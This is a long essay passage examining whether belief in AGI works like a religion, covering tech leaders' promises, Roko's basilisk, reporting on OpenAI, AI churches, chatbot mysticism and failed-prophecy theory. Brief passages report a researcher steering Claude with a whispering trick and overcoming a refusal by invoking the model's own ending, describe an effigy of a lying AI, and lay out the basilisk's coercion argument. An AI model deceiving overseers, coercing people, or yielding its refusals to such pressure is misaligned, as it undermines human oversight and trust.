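The dualism has mostly gone. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman predicted that in the 2030s people would still love their families, play games and "swim in lakes", so he expects them to have bodies. Amodei wants AI to cure most cancers and double the human lifespan, which means repairing bodies so that people can keep them. The alienation has shrunk too. Disease and early death remain the complaint, but ordinary medicine also tries to prevent them.

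People now rarely talk about uploading in public. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei called it almost certainly possible in principle but probably out of reach in the period he was discussing. But company heads may believe more than they say on stage. In 2018, MIT Technology Review reported that Altman had paid $10,000 to join the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains for later uploading. It quoted him as saying he assumed his brain would be uploaded. Kurzweil still expects people to merge with machines.

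The promise of a new world has survived best. Hassabis talks of "radical abundance", and Altman has said that the singularity has begun. Like the promises of a millenarian movement, these are imminent and collective, and they would change nearly everything. But Altman describes a gradual change, and doubling the human lifespan would not end death.

Company heads still often talk as if AGI were guaranteed, though less firmly than they once did. In November, Altman and Brockman offered to do without superintelligence if the alternative was losing control, which implies that its arrival is not preordained. Even the earlier, firmer claims differed from a prophet's. In a 2018 post for CenSAMM, a centre that studies apocalyptic movements, Geraci acknowledged that Kurzweil and Moravec point to progress that anyone can measure, which is more promising than reporting a vision. He doubted that the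 trends would continue long enough, but evidence can settle whether they do.

Warnings of extinction fit the religious pattern least well, although they are the ones newspapers most often call apocalyptic. Geraci distinguishes an apocalypse, which leads to a better world, from a story that is merely *eschatological*, meaning about the end of the world. Most Hollywood disaster films are merely eschatological, and so are Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk and Christiano's warning of a takeover.

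Yudkowsky is closer to the older pattern. In Farrell's account of Becker's book, Yudkowsky and his peers expect a "glorious transhumanist future" if we get AI right and extinction if we get it wrong. But Yudkowsky thinks the outcome for the world is uncertain and depends on technical work and on whether governments stop the research, whereas in Revelation that outcome is certain and only the fate of each soul is in doubt.

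### When only the words are religious

Talk about technology is sounding increasingly religious, according to the headline of an Associated Press article, Fauria (2025), *AI apocalypse?*. Often the resemblance is only in the wording. Farrell reports that Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, warned of AI's "potentially god-like powers", but he was worried about China getting them first, a concern about security rather than religion. Software companies have employed "evangelists" since the 1980s to persuade programmers to use their products.

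*ASI as the New God* (Uyar, 2024) pairs the attributes of God with those of a superintelligence. Omniscience becomes access to huge amounts of data, and omnipresence becomes availability over the internet, a standard that weather forecasts also meet. Uyar says that a superintelligence would not be a deity, but that people might perceive it as one and stop questioning its decisions. That is a reasonable worry, though people can also defer too much to a satnav without worshipping it.

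Some company heads reject the religious framing. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei complains about people who talk as if it were their mission to bring about the new world "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". In his 2026 essay, he warns against thinking about AI's risks in a "quasi-religious" way. Such denials don't settle whether a belief is religious, since implicit religion is by definition something people don't call religious. But they do mean that a critic needs more evidence than Amodei's use of phrases like "rite of passage" for humanity.

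One way to check whether a belief about AI is religious or only worded that way is to replace the religious word with a plain one and see what the claim loses. Sullivan's warning would have been the same if he had said "enormous powers". Kurzweil has said that he hopes to bring back his father, who died in 1970, by building a replica from letters, photographs and other people's memories. Dropping the word "resurrection" doesn't remove the part of this that resembles religion, which is his hope of talking to his father again.

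## What have researchers and reporters observed among believers?

Geraci worked mostly from books, which reveal little about how readers talk and act or how seriously they take the ideas. A few researchers and reporters have studied believers directly by attending a conference, interviewing employees and reading forums. None of them chose their subjects at random, so their work is better evidence of what some believers do than of how many there are.

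### A conference about ending suffering

In 2019 Beth Singler, the anthropologist who compared Roko's basilisk with Pascal's wager, published fieldwork on two groups, presenting one as an example of hope and the other of despair. The hopeful group attended a two-day transhumanist conference at an old British university, run by a philosophical society that undergraduates had founded. The society's Facebook group had 681 members, but only about 60 people came, most of them young white men studying philosophy, science or engineering.

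The society wanted to use reason alone to find one ethical rule that could guide every other ethical decision. A speaker whom Singler calls E said there was "a strong ethical imperative to eliminate unpleasant experiences in sentient beings", and hoped technology would make people happier from birth. Audience members brought up *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that keeps its lower castes content with a drug. E replied that the novel's society was stagnant, whereas happier people would be more active and explore. The discussion then turned to a future in which our descendants, who might not be recognisably human, would live among the stars.

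Singler thinks this follows the pattern of older apocalypses, with technology intervening in history where God once did. In a session for newcomers, she suggested that the society's search for the ultimate good sounded like religious talk about God. The members strongly denied it, and I think they were right on that point. Immanuel Kant and Jeremy Bentham also looked for one principle behind all of ethics, and few people call their theories religions. The promise to end suffering and death resembles religion more closely.

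But E's plan depended mostly on changing human biology, so the conference is better evidence about transhumanists than about people who expect AGI. Singler also withheld the names of the society, the speakers and the university to protect them, so nobody else can check her account or find out what became of the members.

### Roko's basilisk

Singler's example of despair came from the forum LessWrong, where she read discussions without joining in. In the forum's 2016 survey, 84% of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only 30% came from families without religion. Some members said that Roko's basilisk reminded them of what they had heard in Sunday school.

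Roko's full argument goes roughly like this:

1. A future superintelligence will want to do as much good as possible.
2. It could prevent enormous suffering, so every year before it exists is a terrible loss, and it will wish that people had built it sooner.
3. It can't change the past. But if people today predict that it will punish anyone who didn't help, fear may make them help.
4. So it has a reason to be the kind of machine that really does punish them.
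5. Dying first is no escape, because it could simulate dead people and torture the simulations.
6. The threat can only influence people who have thought of it, so anyone who learns of the argument is now in danger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, banned the topic, saying the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". The ban made the basilisk famous. His attempt to suppress it is hard to reconcile with some critics' suspicion that it was a way to frighten people into donating to his research institute.

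Step 4 is the weakest. Once the machine exists, torturing people can't make them have built it any earlier. A defender could reply that the machine might commit itself to a policy, as a government may refuse to pay ransoms even when paying would save a hostage. But the people it threatens can also adopt a policy of never giving in to such threats, in which case the machine gains nothing by making them.

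Step 3 requires people to predict in detail how a mind far more intelligent than their own would reason, before anyone has built it. Step 5 works only if you should fear what happens to a simulation of you as if it were happening to you. Moravec and Kurzweil rely on the same disputed claim about personal identity in their arguments for mind uploading.

Most LessWrong readers rejected the basilisk argument too. In the 2016 survey, about 72% of those who answered the question thought the argument was wrong, while 5% accepted it outright. About 9% had felt anxious about the basilisk, and another 12% had as well but said they worried about everything. "Despair" may be the right word for a few of these people, but not for the forum as a whole.

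### Chants, a bonfire and a bunker

The journalist Karen Hao interviewed around 260 people for *Empire of AI* (Hao, 2025), her history of OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reports that some 90 of them were current or former employees of the company.

Hao divides believers into "boomers" and "doomers". Boomers expect AGI to bring utopia. One person told her that once OpenAI reached AGI it would be "game over, like, the world will be perfect". Doomers expect it to destroy humanity, and she recalls their voices quivering as they told her so. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, she treats them as two factions of one "AGI religion". She says both believe that AGI is possible and coming soon, and conclude that they should control it themselves. She thinks the clash between them helps explain why OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. He returned within days.

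Hao's interviews are good evidence that these people meant what they said, but weaker evidence for her claim that their confidence is "purely based on belief". She also told Scientific American, in *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, that the quest for AGI is "a faith-based idea". OpenAI's staff had some evidence, since they had watched their models improve for years. It would be fairer to say that they went beyond their evidence, though how far is debatable. Not all doomers want to control the technology, either, since Yudkowsky wants everyone to stop building it.

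The best-known stories are about Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. In November 2023, Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that he had led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at the company's 2022 holiday party. Their article drew on conversations with ten current and former employees. They also reported, citing two people familiar with the event, that Sutskever had burned a wooden effigy at a retreat for the company's leaders. In Hao's book, the effigy stands for an AGI that seemed to share human aims until OpenAI discovered it was lying. Sutskever told his colleagues their duty was to destroy it, and repeated the ceremony at a later retreat.

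In 2023 he also told his team, "We’re definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI", and assured them that going inside would be optional. Fortune attributes this to people who were there. Nearly everything the public knows about these scenes comes from Hao's reporting, so the many later articles that repeat them add no independent evidence.

Some of these stories sound less religious in context. Walmart's employees have chanted the company's name at meetings for decades, and some people at OpenAI's party may have joined the chant for fun. Sutskever wanted the bunker because he expected governments to want the technology for themselves, which makes it more like security at a weapons laboratory than a doomsday shelter. The effigy is the best case for calling any of this a ritual, since burning it did nothing to make AI more honest. But it represented a model that deceives the people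 checking it, which is a technical problem researchers test for.

Hao acknowledged to Big Think that many technology companies give their staff a sense of mission, but she thinks OpenAI went further, with a "quasi-religious sense of purpose". Testing that comparison would require similar interviews at other companies. Anthropic's employees might sound much the same, and so might people at a start-up that sells an ordinary product.

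### A church for an AI god

In 2015, Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future. Its tax filings gave its purpose as the "realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence", as TechNewsWorld's *The Rise of AI* reported after Wired interviewed him in 2017.

In Farsight's interview *Deus in Machina*, Singler describes Levandowski's reasoning as a kind of Turing test for divinity, in which an AI that can do everything a god can do is effectively a god. Levandowski didn't mean a god of thunder and lightning. But most religious believers think a god is more than a list of powers, and Singler notes that they would find the idea of designing and building one ridiculous.

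He closed the church in February 2021 and gave its remaining money, more than $172,000, to a civil-rights legal fund. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he announced its revival in November 2023 and told Bloomberg that a "couple thousand people" were joining him. He described machines that would "see everything, be everywhere, know everything" and might guide us.

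The figure of a couple of thousand people comes from Levandowski himself. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023), a university record of religious movements, repeats it without an independent count. The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* describes the first version of the church as existing only in registered paperwork and headlines. The filing is therefore good evidence that Levandowski wanted to found an AI religion, but very weak evidence that people practised it.

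Newer groups have formed around chatbots. In May 2025 Miles Klee reported in Rolling Stone on people whose partners or relatives believed that ChatGPT had revealed cosmic truths to them or chosen them for a mission. That September Adele Lopez described on LessWrong how users were sharing mystical texts written with their chatbots, many about spirals, and how other users then gave these texts to their own chatbots. Klee relied largely on worried families and Lopez on public posts, so both would have missed anyone who tried this briefly and lost interest. These users seem to revere a chatbot they already have, which is different from waiting for AGI.

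### Looking for prayer on Reddit

Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts and Prayers*, examined many more people's words. They use the term "GPTheology" for treating ChatGPT and similar models as semi-divine oracles, and looked for it in posts on Reddit, a site made up of discussion forums:

1. They chose six forums, including ones on the singularity, transhumanism and Christianity.
2. They searched these for phrases on four themes: AI as a god, AI as a saviour, prophecies about AI, and prayer or ritual.
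3. For each theme they took the 30 top-ranked posts from the relevant forums, with up to ten comments on each post. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, they had 2,051 texts.
4. Llama 3, a small language model, extracted the "religious or spiritual points", producing 7,857 short statements.
5. A program repeatedly merged the most similar statements and had the language model summarise each merger. This left 29 groups of related ideas, and the researchers labelled the main ones with parts of a religion, such as miracles, prophets and rituals.

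Some users hoped to escape death by uploading their minds. Others had given a chatbot their old conversations with someone who had died so that they could talk to that person again, which they called "a blessing". One user stayed polite to chatbots so that the machines would spare him when the revolution came. Another offered to die for "the AI Goddess", perhaps as a joke.

Cheres and colleagues searched for phrases such as "worship AI" and "AI god", so they were bound to find religious language. This weakens their argument that the religious framing arose naturally from these discussions because users chose such language themselves. Some of their other search phrases were too broad. They counted "I ask AI for life advice" towards prayer and ritual, although asking for advice need not be religious. They also counted "Singularity is near" towards prophecy, although it could refer to Kurzweil's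 best-known book, *The Singularity Is Near*.

The language model added a second bias, because it was instructed to find religious points and found nearly four per text. The researchers don't report having people check a sample of these statements against the original posts. A summary that merges two statements may also express something neither user believed.

The results also group together people with very different beliefs. In the Christianity forum, a popular thread suggested that joining human brains to AI could produce the Antichrist. People who believe that are applying an old religion to AI, while someone who hopes to upload his mind may have no religion at all. Singler told Farsight that such statements lie on a spectrum from the metaphorical to the metaphysical, and that an observer can't always prove where one belongs. This is even harder to determine with a language model, which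 had only short posts to work from and no way to check whether the writers were joking.

The study still shows that some ordinary users say these things in their own words. Its most persuasive cases are the people who talked to simulations of dead loved ones, because they describe what they did and what it meant to them.

### Two conversations with Claude

It can be hard to tell how much of the mysticism in a conversation comes from the user and how much from the chatbot. In March 2024, Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, held two conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the first about consciousness (43,000 words) and the second about the end of the world (14,000 words). *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) traces where the ideas in them came from.

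Shanahan had to steer Claude toward these subjects. He opened the first conversation with a trick someone had posted on LessWrong, whispering in text that nobody would see Claude's reply if it whispered back. In the second, he had Claude play a computer with godlike powers, then called on Maitreya, the future Buddha. Claude wrote a speech in which Maitreya promised a new age. When Claude later refused to go further into a story of self-destruction, he persuaded it by pointing out that this copy of Claude would cease to exist when the conversation ended.

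Shanahan and Singler found material from Buddhism, science fiction and little-known online movements in Claude's replies. One theme was *hyperstition*, the idea that a story can come true because it changes how people act. They suggest thinking of the model as playing a character, which would explain why it can sound like a prophet in one conversation and a tax adviser in the next. They studied only two conversations, both guided by a researcher who knew exactly what he was looking for, so we can't infer how often Claude said such things to other users.

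Their account of the online community is more informative about belief. Janus, a pseudonymous member, was well known for getting Claude to produce strange, visionary writing. When someone asked on X what Janus was doing, one person called it entertainment and another compared it to greeting an alien creature with warmth. Roko, known for the "Roko's basilisk" thought experiment, dismissed it as a bid for attention. Shanahan suggested that Janus was studying an exotic "mind-like artefact", testing philosophical ideas, making art and having fun, all at once. Janus agreed. A reader who saw only the transcripts could easily have mistaken Janus's work for worship.

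Later models needed less steering to produce mystical text. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, usually drifted towards discussing consciousness and then spiritual themes. So mystical text from a chatbot is, by itself, poor evidence that its user holds mystical beliefs.

### How established religions have answered

Karsten Wendland, who has studied claims that AI might become conscious, spoke on 28 May 2022 at the Katholikentag, a large gathering of German Catholics, in Stuttgart. In his talk, *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?* ("May machines (be able to) think?"), he said that "belief in artificial intelligence" was gaining followers, especially in an uninformed and naive form, but he gave no figures (Wendland, 2022). His main example was Way of the Future, whose founders, he said, expected their god to be grateful to them for creating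 it.

Wendland also described a mayoral election in a suburb of Tokyo, where a candidate who put a robot on his posters and promised to let AI make the important decisions came third. Voters in several countries who were asked why they might support an AI said it would be fairer and less corruptible than a politician. They may have trusted it too much, but their reasons were about politicians, and people can prefer an AI to a corrupt politician without believing it is divine.

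The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI that Pope Francis approved, observes that some scientists and futurists are optimistic about AGI, and that some people turn to AI for meaning as society loses touch with God. It warns that putting something people have made in God's place is idolatry, and that AI may be more seductive than the idols in the Bible because it can speak, or seem to. But because AI reflects the people who made it, the note says, "it is not AI that is ultimately deified and worshipped, but humanity itself".

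The Vatican's note distinguishes AGI optimists from people who turn to AI for meaning, which critics of the "AGI religion" often fail to do. A lonely person who confides in a chatbot every night may never have heard of AGI. Like Geraci, the note criticises transhumanists for treating the body as an obstacle. But it also says that the possibility of AI threatening humanity's survival "demands serious attention", though it considers misuse by people the more immediate concern.

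Francis's successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. He presented it at the Vatican on 25 May 2026 with Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah present. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compares it with Francis's work on climate change. The church was treating the AI companies as participants in a public argument, which is not how it would usually treat the founders of a rival faith.

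Singler told Farsight that some Muslims debate whether pursuing AI is permissible at all, given the prohibition on making humanlike things. Some also want more Arabic texts in the training data so that models reflect Islamic thought, but she wonders whether a program that breaks a sacred text into pieces and generates new wording suits a tradition in which preserving the exact text matters so much. She also mentions Hindus who connect AI with Kalki, the last incarnation of Vishnu, whom they expect to restore the world at the end of the present age.

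Many congregations simply use AI as a tool, and a priest can draft a sermon with a chatbot without revering it. A chapel in Lucerne put an AI Jesus in its confessional. Cheres and colleagues list chatbots for the Quran, the Gita and the Catholic catechism, as well as a Lutheran service in Germany that ChatGPT led in 2023.

### How common is it?

None of these studies measured how common religious belief about AI is. Singler watched about 60 people at one conference, Hao interviewed people because they knew OpenAI, and Cheres and colleagues selected posts for their religious wording.

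Surveys about AGI dates can't show whether belief in AGI works like a religion, because a person can expect AGI next year without treating it as sacred. Surveys about machine consciousness don't help much either, because people can think something has experiences without worshipping it, as most do with dogs. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans about ChatGPT in 2023, and about two-thirds thought it might have at least some degree of experience.

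The LessWrong survey came closer because it measured whether a known group accepted a specific claim separately from whether the claim frightened them. A survey of AI workers could do the same, but it would have to cover when each person expects AGI, whether they think it will end death or scarcity, what they have changed in their lives because of it, and what evidence would change their mind. If a worker expects AGI in 2028 and has moved his savings, but would revise the date if progress stalled, he is making a plan. Hao's description is more likely to fit a worker who has done the same but can't name anything that would change his mind.

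## What does the belief do for the people and institutions that hold it?

A worker who expects AGI in 2028 and can't name anything that would change his mind may be getting something from the belief besides a forecast. Sociologists call what a belief does for people its function. It's easy to suggest a function, but proving one would require comparing believers with similar nonbelievers, which hardly anyone has done for AGI. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, memos and public events, which can show what the belief does for some people but not how often it does so.

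### Purpose, company and a ranking of causes

If AGI is close, a programmer at an AI company is working on one of the most important events in history. Believing this can give them a sense of purpose that matters more to them than money. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the *AI 2027* project, resigned from OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as AGI approached. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the demand once the press found out, and he kept the shares.

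People who expect AGI soon also form communities. In San Francisco and Berkeley, some of them share houses, go to the same parties and ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI destroying humanity. If someone's friends, housemates and employer all expect AGI soon, changing their mind may put their friendships, home and job at risk. Army officers and ballet dancers live in much the same way, so a community like this doesn't require a strange belief.

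The belief also tells people which causes come first. In 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AGI. O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay that Noema magazine published that December, objects to the effective altruist reasoning behind such decisions, in which "hypothetical future lives eclipse the suffering of people living today". Nick Bostrom gave a famous version of the sum in 2013. Suppose the future could contain 10¹⁶ human lives, and a project reduces the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. Then

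expected lives saved = 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

If the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives, reducing the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸ is worth a hundred million lives, more than any malaria charity can save. The weak point is that nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so a donor could claim it for almost any project that mentions AI.

But AI risk can take priority even without counting future people. For someone who accepts a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, the lower end of Evan Hubinger's estimate, the expected toll is 800 million of the eight billion people alive today. O'Sullivan's objection doesn't apply to that calculation, which depends on whether 10% is roughly right.

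### A way to face death

Some believers hope that AI will save them from dying. Adam Becker finds the vision of an "immortal future in space" in Kurzweil, Vinge and Yudkowsky, according to Farrell's Lawfare review, which quotes Becker's book. Becker would rather people acknowledged their physical limits.

Fear of death doesn't seem to explain why people believe in AGI. According to terror management theory in psychology, people cling to a worldview to manage that fear, and so defend it harder after a reminder that they will die. But when 17 laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments in a project called Many Labs 4, the reminder made no detectable difference. AI Impacts also found that older people don't predict AGI any sooner, as they might if fear of death drove the belief. The fear also can't easily explain why some people expect AI to kill everyone within a decade, since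 that expectation is unlikely to comfort them.

### Missionaries and mercenaries

In June 2025 Meta was trying to hire OpenAI's researchers, reportedly with offers of up to $100 million. Altman told his staff in a memo obtained by WIRED that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". WIRED had also reported that many OpenAI staff were working 80 hours a week. Belief in a mission is useful to an employer because people who have it will work longer hours and turn down better pay. However, Silicon Valley investors were praising missionaries long before AGI became fashionable, and several of OpenAI's researchers accepted Meta's offers.

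O'Sullivan's main example of loyalty comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to fire Altman and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back. OpenAI had recruited them with talk of saving humanity, and O'Sullivan concludes from their revolt that "it was about profit". They had money at stake, since a planned sale of employees' shares at a company valuation of $86 billion would probably have collapsed. But many of them may also have thought that OpenAI couldn't carry out its mission without Altman. Either motive would have led them to make the threat, so the revolt isn't evidence of which mattered more.

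O'Sullivan also argues that safety teams give companies moral cover, because routine regulation looks trivial beside papers on preventing extinction. Safety teams probably do help a company's reputation, but they also do the company some harm, as Anthropic found when Coxon resigned and Hubinger published his estimate.

### Money that present revenue would not justify

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of a 2025 report, that companies have made AGI central to their pitch to investors. O'Sullivan adds that if a company is building humanity's last invention, ordinary business measures may seem irrelevant.

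The promise of AGI can attract money from people who think it is almost certainly false. By late 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, or about 38 times its sales of roughly $13 billion that year. Someone who cared only about AGI could have reached that price without believing in it very strongly. If AGI were worth $50 trillion to whoever built it first, a 1% chance of being first would be worth $500 billion.

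But an investor could have reached that price by looking only at sales. OpenAI's revenue had more than tripled in a year. If it tripled in each of the next two years, $500 billion would be only about four times sales, which is ordinary for a software company. The valuation alone isn't enough to tell which reasoning investors used, and they may well have used both.

Revenue is also evidence about AI itself. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added revenue to their methods for predicting when AI will automate coding, alongside the speed-up programmers get from using AI. Customers who pay for a coding agent month after month presumably find it useful, whatever they think about superintelligence.

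### A reason to race, spend or wait

In January 2025 Donald Trump announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. SoftBank's Masayoshi Son said that AGI was coming very soon and that superintelligence would follow. The money was private, but Trump promised to use emergency powers to help the companies get electricity. In *The Myth of AGI*, published by Tech Policy Press, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that people define AGI in whatever way suits their finances, and that the plainest case is the $100 billion profit threshold in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI.

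AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example is Eric Schmidt, who dismissed worries about data centres' effect on the climate by arguing that people won't organise to stop climate change anyway, so AGI is the best hope of solving it. A promise that large can justify almost any harm or expense, since no ordinary project can offer as much. But engineers already know how to build wind farms and insulate houses, and a superintelligence would still have to persuade governments to pay for them.

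The institute also says that AGI gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing AI affects their citizens, and that both the Biden and Trump administrations used investment, executive power and the absence of rules to keep American companies ahead. O'Sullivan, by contrast, thinks governments are regulating AI but have aimed their strongest rules at future systems instead of at the software that already manages warehouse workers and helps police decide whom to watch.

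O'Sullivan's American example is Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to share safety information with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, almost 11 months before O'Sullivan's essay appeared. Warehouse workers didn't get better protection as a result, which suggests that concern about future AI hadn't been preventing it.

Politicians who believe in AGI can use it to argue for or against regulation. They don't need it to justify a race. In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Congress approved about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, citing competition with China. The prospect of AGI may make such subsidies larger.

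### How a promise can help to pay for itself

The sociology of expectations is the study of how promises about a technology attract money, people and rules, and so help to shape the technology. It grew up in the 1990s around researchers such as Harro van Lente and Arie Rip in the Netherlands, who noticed that a promise, once enough people accept it, turns into a requirement. Engineers begin by saying that something could be built. Before long, managers are saying that it must be, because a competitor might build it first. For AI the loop runs roughly like this:

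1. A speaker promises AGI within a few years.
2. Investors put in money in case it is true, and rival companies do the same so as not to fall behind.
3. The companies buy chips and hire researchers, many of whom leave other kinds of work.
4. The models improve, because more computing power and more research do improve them.
5. The speaker presents the improvement as evidence for the promise and asks for more money.

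O'Sullivan calls this process "the manufacture of inevitability". In his account, researchers who might have worked on other kinds of AI join laboratories that train ever larger language models, and the range of possible futures narrows to match the prediction "because it commanded resources". He also thinks the public carries much of the risk, because investors keep the profits if the breakthroughs come, while everyone else is left with data centres that need enormous amounts of power if they don't.

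A prophecy can come true entirely because people believe it. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, came true partly because chipmakers published shared roadmaps that set out what every supplier should have ready and when, but the doubling also had to be physically possible.

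AGI is more like Moore's law than a bank run, since money can buy computing power and staff but can't guarantee what they will achieve. A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose that each dollar spent produces enough visible progress to attract another *g* dollars. If *g* is below 1, the total from the first dollar is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g)

If *g* is 0.8, one dollar brings in five dollars in total before the funding stops. Speakers can raise *g* for a while by promising more, but it will fall again unless the results arrive.

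In the 1980s, the Reagan administration was alarmed by Japan's Fifth Generation project and spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which was supposed to produce broad advances in AI for the armed forces. AI Now says the initiative failed even by its own goals and points out that, like current AI development, it depended on scaling up computing power. The example is a fair warning about wasted public money but a weaker parallel with the present. The cycle of promises and spending broke down in the 1980s but has continued in the 2020s, probably because this time the spending bought better models.

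AI Now also wrote that talk of AGI "masks the shallowness of today's AI models", and cited an early 2025 survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would lead to AGI. They may still be right about AGI, but it is hard to call today's models shallow now that Anthropic's Claude has helped to find a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In October 2026, Todd reviewed his March 2025 article, which many readers had dismissed as company hype, and found that its figures for AI's abilities by the end of 2026 had been too low. Investors who put money into AI in 2025 because they expected rapid progress were mostly right about the progress, though they could still lose money.

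The loop does make that evidence harder to interpret. METR's graph rises partly because people who expected it to rise paid for the chips. The models' abilities are no less real for that, but the trend depends on continued spending, so anyone extending it to 2030 is also predicting what investors will do.

### Does predicting doom help the companies?

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks warnings of extinction help sell AI products. She argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get "incredibly rich". AI Now argues that the warnings advertise the product because they portray flawed systems as all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China. O'Sullivan thinks they make company heads look like humanity's reluctant but indispensable guardians.

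Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed. The history doesn't support this. Good worried about controlling ultraintelligent machines in 1965, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about extinction when no company had such a machine to sell. O'Sullivan traces the idea through the same people and gives a better account, in which companies took up an existing fear and found it useful.

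People and institutions also lose something by holding the belief. Companies usually deny that their products might kill customers, as tobacco companies did for decades with cigarettes and cancer. An AI company that agrees its product might kill everyone gives arguments to politicians like Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, and unsettles its own staff. Some of the best-known warnings also come from people who gave something up to make them. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers.

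A company might still benefit if its warnings led to rules that only large firms could afford to follow. Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 to license the most powerful models. But OpenAI opposed a safety bill for such models that California's legislature passed in 2024. Its opposition counts against the idea that the company was warning people in order to get regulated, and supports O'Sullivan's suspicion that companies drop the warnings when they become expensive.

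The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms is easier to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which already worried them more. The experiments measured the public's immediate reactions, so they don't rule out that a minister with limited money and time would neglect one danger to deal with another.

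### When the date passes

Someone who has built a career and a circle of friends around AGI has a lot to lose if it doesn't arrive when expected. Religious groups that predicted the end of the world have faced the same problem, and they have found several ways to keep their belief after the date passed.

The simplest response to a failed prediction is to postpone the date. William Miller, a farmer and preacher from New York State, expected Christ to return by March 1844. When that failed, his followers settled on 22 October. Musk similarly postponed his date for AI smarter than any human.

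A group can also redefine the event. Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, traces Jehovah's Witnesses' calculations about the last days through four periods, including a change to the whole chronology in 1935. He argues that the Witnesses, unlike most scholars, don't treat prophecy as a prediction that can simply fail. Descriptions of the singularity have changed in a similar way, from Vinge's wall to Altman's gentle slope.

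Believers may also decide that the event did happen, but out of sight. Some of Miller's followers concluded that he had the right day, but that Christ had begun a new work in heaven instead of returning to earth. The Seventh-day Adventists grew out of this group. The rumour in January 2025 that OpenAI had secretly built AGI let believers in AGI explain a missed prediction in the same way.

Finally, a group can take credit for preventing the disaster, and sometimes it is right. Programmers spent years fixing computers that would have misread the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided there had never been a problem. One way to check is to look at places that did less. Italy and South Korea prepared late and had few serious failures, which suggests that the danger was smaller than the warnings implied but doesn't show that there was none.

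Any of these moves can be honest. Builders postpone work when it rains, and important things sometimes happen out of sight. For example, physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, and the public heard about it in 1945. A move is honest if the person has a reason for the new story other than needing to replace the old one.

### *When Prophecy Fails*

People who expect believers to cling harder to their belief after a predicted date passes without the event are usually thinking of *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that beings from other planets had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined her group, all pretending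 to be believers.

They predicted that when a prophecy fails, believers will recruit more eagerly than before, provided that five conditions hold:

- They believe deeply, and the belief affects how they behave.
- They have done things for it that are hard to undo.
- It is specific enough for events to refute it.
- Events do refute it, and they notice.
- They have other believers around them.

The reasoning is that it hurts to have given up a job for something false. Festinger called the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash *cognitive dissonance*. Believers can't undo the sacrifice or deny that the flood didn't come, but if they persuade more people, the belief will start to seem true again. According to the book, this is what happened. Early on 21 December, Martin received a message that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and members who had been turning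 reporters away began telephoning newspapers.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with the researchers' notes, which a Michigan archive had recently unsealed. He found that the group had been recruiting all along. That September, a magazine had printed a letter about the prophecy from Charles Laughead, a physician and Martin's chief follower, although the book claims no editor took it up. The researchers also counted similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a friend spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, but the book describes this as a period of little recruiting. On 18 December she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, which the book gives as an example of recruiting in earnest.

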